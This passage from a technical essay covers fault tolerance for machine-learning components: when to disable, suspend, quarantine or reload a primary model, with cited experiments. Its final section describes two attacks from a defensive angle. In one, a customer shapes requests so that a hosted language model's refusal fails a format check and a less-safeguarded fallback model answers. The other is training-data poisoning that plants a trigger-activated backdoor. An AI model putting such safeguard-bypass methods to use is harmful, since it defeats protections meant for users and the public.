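A longer run of rejections is stronger evidence of a persistent fault. Suppose there is 1 chance in 100,000 that the primary has such a fault when the run begins, and that the test rejects 90 per cent of outputs from a faulty primary and 2 per cent from a healthy one. By Bayes' rule, if the inputs are independent, each rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by 90/2, or 45. The probability of a fault is about 0.05 per cent after one rejection, 2 per cent after two, 48 per cent after three and 98 per cent after four. Each output that passes divides the odds by 9.8, so one pass after three rejections lowers the probability from 48 per cent to about 9 per cent.

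How likely damage must be before disabling the primary is worthwhile depends on the harm done by disabling a healthy primary and by keeping a damaged one. Suppose the system delivers a wrong answer on 1 per cent of inputs with a healthy primary and on 2 per cent with the alternate alone. Disabling a healthy primary then adds 1 percentage point of wrong answers. If the primary is damaged and all its outputs are wrong, the test still passes 10 per cent of them, and the alternate delivers a wrong answer on 2 per cent of the remaining inputs. Keeping the damaged primary therefore leads to wrong answers on 11.8 per cent of inputs, 9.8 points more than disabling it. On these figures, disabling the primary reduces expected wrong answers once the probability of damage is above about 9 per cent, which happens at the third rejection in a row.

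A damaged model may be much harder to recognise than this. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues damaged three classifiers of German traffic signs by replacing one weight in the first layer of each with a random value. They chose the random seeds so that all three would lose a similar amount of accuracy. The damaged classifiers were still right on 75 to 77 per cent of 12,630 test images, down from 92 to 96 per cent.

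If the test catches four-fifths of such a model's errors and raises a few false alarms, it rejects about 20 per cent of the model's outputs. Each rejection multiplies the odds of damage by only 10, so the probability of damage reaches 50 per cent only after five rejections in a row. The first such run takes about 3,900 inputs on average. Counting rejections over a longer period works much better for partial damage, because 100 inputs would produce about 20 rejections from the damaged model and 2 from a healthy one.

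### Fog and other runs of hard inputs

These calculations assume that rejections of a healthy primary's outputs are independent, but on the road they come in clusters. Ferreira and colleagues list fog, snow, night and sunset among the conditions that training data cannot fully cover, and note that companies' reports on their self-driving cars show such conditions affecting perception. Even in clear weather, ten successive video frames may show the same dirty sign, and ten rejections caused by that sign are hardly more informative than one.

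Suppose that one run in a thousand takes place in fog, that the test rejects 60 per cent of a healthy primary's outputs there, and that all the other figures stay the same. After four rejections in a row, the probability of damage is about 5 per cent instead of 98, because fog is a hundred times as common as damage and each rejection favours damage over fog by a factor of only 1.5. Damage becomes the more likely explanation only after twelve rejections in a row.

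When both models keep failing on the same inputs, the cause is more likely to be the inputs than a damaged primary. In the earlier chain where the alternate repeated 60 per cent of the primary's errors, the test rejected the alternate on 35 per cent of the inputs on which it had rejected a healthy primary. If the primary were damaged and the inputs were ordinary, the test would reject the alternate at its usual rate of 12.5 per cent.

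A failure may also come from something the models share. A camera with defective pixels sends the same bad image to every model, so a rule that disables each model after a few rejections would disable them all. The proper fix is to repair the camera or switch to a spare.

### Known-answer inputs

The system can separate the two causes more directly by testing the primary model on stored inputs with known correct outputs. Fog on the road, for example, doesn't affect a stored photograph. If the primary model gets the stored images right but fails on live ones, the problem is probably in the live images.

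The stored set has to be large enough to reveal partial damage. The falls in accuracy that Wen and colleagues measured imply that each damaged classifier misclassified at least 16 to 21 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly. If each stored image independently had a 20 per cent chance of exposing the damage, a damaged model would pass a set of eight images about 17 per cent of the time and a set of 21 less than 1 per cent of the time.

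Each test image reveals more about a model when the check compares the full numerical output instead of only the predicted class. Yoo, Roy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Energy-Efficient Operation of Neural Operators for Virtual Sensing*, with networks that estimate a whole physical field, such as the pressure at thousands of points in a heat exchanger, from a few measurements. A process running one of these networks must reproduce eight recorded outputs bit for bit, twice each, before it may answer requests.

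Such an exact comparison requires records made on the same kind of machine. When Yoo and colleagues moved the heat-exchanger model from a workstation to a small embedded computer, its accuracy stayed practically the same, but all 310 test outputs changed in at least some bits. A healthy model on the embedded computer would therefore have failed every check against the workstation's records.

The comparison should also use the original records, because comparing two new runs can miss a change that affects both. In another of their experiments, a process temporarily had too little memory. Once memory was available again, its outputs were consistent with each other but differed from the original output in 524,014 of 524,288 values, even though the weights were the same.

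Other checks look for damage without running the model. *Recovery Blocks in Actions*, by Anderson and Kerr, proposed a computer architecture that combined support for recovery blocks with strong detection of corrupted code and data. A modern equivalent is to compute a checksum of the weights in memory and compare it with that of the released model. This detects a flipped bit in a weight regardless of the model's inputs, but it cannot detect a chip that multiplies correct weights wrongly. Known-answer inputs can detect such a chip if they happen to use the defective circuit.

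A system should not rely on the primary model to diagnose its own failure. One standard backup design in aviation relies on the main component to detect that it has failed, suspend itself and alert the backup. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that systems built around trained models can do this.

### Quarantine and requalification

Yoo and colleagues also tested what happens when the weights of a running model change. Before each request, a guard checks for recorded changes to the weights. If it finds one, the system quarantines the process, which then answers no more requests. The system can then start a new process from a clean copy of the same model and requalify it by testing it on the eight known-answer inputs before it enters service.

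They changed the weights of two networks that predict the flow of fluid through porous material, and ran each network once in three configurations:

| Configuration | Wrong answers delivered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guard before each request, with replacement | 0 | New process passed the known-answer test and entered service |
| Guard before each request, without replacement | 0 | Process stayed in quarantine and refused all three requests |
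| Comparison with recorded answers after 16 requests | 16 | No recovery attempted |

The two networks behaved alike. Each network was run only once per configuration, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it fails. Yoo and colleagues did not try replacing the process without requalifying it, so the results do not show how much the known-answer test contributed. The guard also depends on the software recording each change to the weights, and some kinds of change are not recorded.

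Halfway through each of twelve one-minute trials with the heat-exchanger model, Yoo and colleagues either changed the weights or stopped the process. A replacement process was ready after 3.8 to 4.6 seconds. Of 7,200 requests, 6,631 received the correct recorded answer, 503 arrived while no process was available, and 66 had waited too long by the time the system could handle them. An alternate could have answered those 503 requests, so quarantine works well alongside a recovery block.

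### Suspension and trial periods

Quarantining a damaged primary requires a way to recognise the damage. Where the acceptance test is the only evidence, suspending the primary for a limited time is a compromise between retrying it immediately and disabling it permanently. The table compares several rules, using the earlier rejection rates of 2 per cent for a healthy primary and 90 per cent for a damaged one. It assumes that inputs are independent and that every output from a damaged primary is wrong, and it counts only the primary's wrong answers.

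| Rule | Healthy primary | Damaged primary |
|---|---|---|
| Try it again on the next input | Stays in service | Wrong answer on 1 input in 10 |
| Disable at the first rejection | Lasts 50 inputs on average | 0.1 wrong answers in total |
| Disable after three rejections in a row | Lasts about 128,000 inputs on average | 0.4 wrong answers in total |
| Suspend for 100 inputs after each rejection | Handles a third of inputs | Wrong answer on about 1 input in 900 |
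| Suspend for 100 inputs after three rejections in a row | Handles more than 99.9% of inputs | Wrong answer on about 1 input in 280 |

Disabling the primary after three rejections does well on both measures, but 128,000 inputs is only about three and a half hours at ten images a second, and one bank of fog could get the primary disabled much sooner. If the primary is suspended instead, it returns when the fog has lifted, but a damaged primary would keep returning too. Doubling the length of the suspension each time the primary fails on its return would make these returns less and less frequent.

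The system can reduce the risk further by starting with a trial period, in which the primary processes live inputs but the system still delivers the alternate's answers. Suppose the primary has to pass the acceptance test five times in a row to return. A healthy primary would succeed in 90 per cent of trials and a badly damaged one in only 1 in 100,000, but the partly damaged model with a rejection rate of 20 per cent would succeed in 33 per cent. Requiring 20 passes in a row cuts that to about 1 per cent, but a healthy model then fails a third of its trials and has to try again.

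During a trial period, the system must run two models on every input. The trial also gives misleading results if the fog has not lifted, because a healthy primary will keep failing. Known-answer inputs avoid this problem, but they don't test how the primary performs in current conditions. The system could first use known-answer inputs to rule out damage, then run a trial on live inputs to check whether conditions have improved.

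### Reloading clean weights

Reloading the weights from a protected copy repairs a flipped bit, and nobody has to confirm first that a bit flipped. If the primary was healthy, the reload changes nothing and only takes time. In Gudipaty and colleagues' tests, loading a model from disk took up to half a second. Wrongly suspecting a healthy primary therefore does much less harm if the system reloads it than if the system disables it. Reloading cannot repair a defective chip, and it doesn't remove faults that came from training, because the protected copy has them too.

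Wen and colleagues studied reloading models at regular intervals, which they call proactive rejuvenation. Their system runs up to three different models side by side and votes on their outputs. It reloads any model that has stopped responding, and every few minutes it also reloads one at random, even if nothing seems wrong. The random reloads are meant to undo undetected damage, including damage by an attacker who keeps the model responsive to avoid suspicion.

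They calculated the effect on the traffic-sign classifiers with a mathematical model in which each classifier moves between healthy, compromised and non-functional states. On average, a healthy classifier becomes compromised after 1,523 seconds (about 25 minutes) and stops responding after another 1,523. A reload takes half a second. The table gives the expected reliability with and without a routine reload every five minutes.

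| System | Without routine reloads | With routine reloads |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two models | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three models | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Without routine reloads, a single classifier spends half its time healthy, with 93.7 per cent accuracy, and half compromised, with 76.0 per cent, so its accuracy averages 84.8 per cent. With a reload every five minutes, it is compromised only about 9 per cent of the time. Two models appear to do better than three because the voter gives no answer when two models disagree, and the calculation does not count a missing answer as a failure.

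The figures for three models are doubtful. The paper puts the reliability of three healthy models at 98.9 per cent, but its own overlap figure implies that any two of them are both wrong on 2.3 per cent of images. The paper counts every such image as a failure of the three-model system, so reliability cannot be above 97.7 per cent. The formulas also give three compromised models a much higher reliability (92.7 per cent) than one healthy and two compromised ones (81.6 per cent).

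The benefit of routine reloads also depends on how often damage occurs. Wen and colleagues took their 25-minute figure from earlier research on autonomous vehicles and acknowledged that such values are hard to estimate and vary greatly between situations. If models were damaged once a year, reloading them every five minutes would make almost no difference. Reloading also helped less when the healthy models were inaccurate, and the gain was marginal once their error rate exceeded about 20 per cent.

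Wen and colleagues also tested routine reloads in CARLA, a driving simulator. Three versions of the object detector YOLOv5 voted on what was in front of the car. If they did not agree, the car kept the same speed and steering. Damage came after 8 seconds on average, much faster than in the calculation, because each run lasted only about 30 seconds. The system reloaded one detector every 3 seconds.

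On eight routes with five runs each, the car with routine reloads had no collisions in 40 runs, while the car without them collided in 33. On one of the routes, longer intervals led to more collisions:

| Interval between reloads | Runs with a collision | Share of frames in collision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 5 seconds | 1 of 5 | 1.3% |
| 7 seconds | 2 of 5 | 8.9% |
| 9 seconds | 3 of 5 | 10.4% |
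| No routine reloads | 4 of 5 | 9.7% |

The simulation gave reloading an advantage that a real car would lack. It directed reloads to compromised detectors with a probability of two-thirds, which requires knowing which ones are compromised. If one of three detectors were compromised, a random choice would find it only a third of the time. With five runs per interval, the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, though the overall result of 0 against 33 could not.

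Neither this experiment nor the one by Yoo and colleagues compared a recovery block of different models with and without disabling the primary. The experiments support reloading and requalification as repairs for damaged weights, but they don't measure what a system loses by disabling a healthy primary.

### Returning control in Simplex

In a Simplex system, the monitor checks only where a command would lead, so a takeover is little evidence that the complex controller is damaged. The same controller may be adequate again once the vehicle has moved away from the danger, which is why some versions, such as Phan and colleagues', return control to it.

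The conditions for returning control to the primary model should be stricter than those for letting it keep control. Suppose a drone's simple controller takes over when the drone is 2 metres from a wall and hands control back at 2.1 metres. If the complex controller still heads for the wall, control could pass back and forth several times a second. Waiting until the drone is 5 metres away prevents the rapid switching, but the drone may still approach the wall over and over. A limit on the number of attempts, like the one in the InFeR robot, stops the repeated approaches.

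Fenn and colleagues warn that switching can itself be safety-critical when the backup only approximates what the main component does. Engineers may learn where a trained model performs badly, and so where the system should switch, only while developing that model. They usually do this work to a less strict standard than the monitor needs. The same problem presumably applies to deciding when it is safe to switch back.

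### Rejections that an attacker provokes

An attacker can exploit a rule that disables a failed primary. Suppose someone wants a car to use its weaker sign classifier, perhaps because they know how to fool it. They put stickers on a sign so that the primary misreads it and the map test rejects the result. If the car retries the primary on every image, it goes back to using the primary once the sign is out of view. But if it disables the primary after three rejections in a row, seeing one altered sign for a third of a second could make it use the weaker classifier for the rest of the journey. Rules that lock an account after several wrong passwords have the same weakness, because anyone can use them to lock out the owner.

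Known-answer inputs are a good defence against this attack, because stickers on a sign cannot change the photographs stored in the car. If the system disables the primary only after it fails on these stored images, an attacker who provokes rejections triggers only a brief check. Limiting how long each suspension lasts also reduces what the attacker gains.

With a hosted language model, the attacker may be a customer. Suppose the alternate is a smaller model with weaker safeguards, and the service falls back to it whenever the primary's answer fails a format check. A customer could ask for something the primary should refuse, in a format that a refusal does not fit, and get an answer from the alternate instead. Retrying the primary on the next request does not prevent this, because the customer can make it fail the check every time. The alternate therefore has to meet the same safety requirements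 as the primary. Disabling the primary would be worse than retrying it, because one customer's failed checks could move everyone else to the alternate too, unless the service counted failures separately for each customer.

There is a stronger reason to take the primary out of service if an attacker has tampered with the model itself. Reloading clean weights removes the tampering, but the attacker may use the same weakness in the software to get in again. Wen and colleagues suggest loading a different model, or one that runs on different software, so that the same attack may no longer work.

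If the attacker planted the behaviour through the training data, reloading the model does not remove it. Known-answer inputs are unlikely to reveal it, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger pattern. The primary should stay disabled until engineers have retrained it on clean data, and the alternate is a safe replacement only if it was not trained on the same poisoned data.
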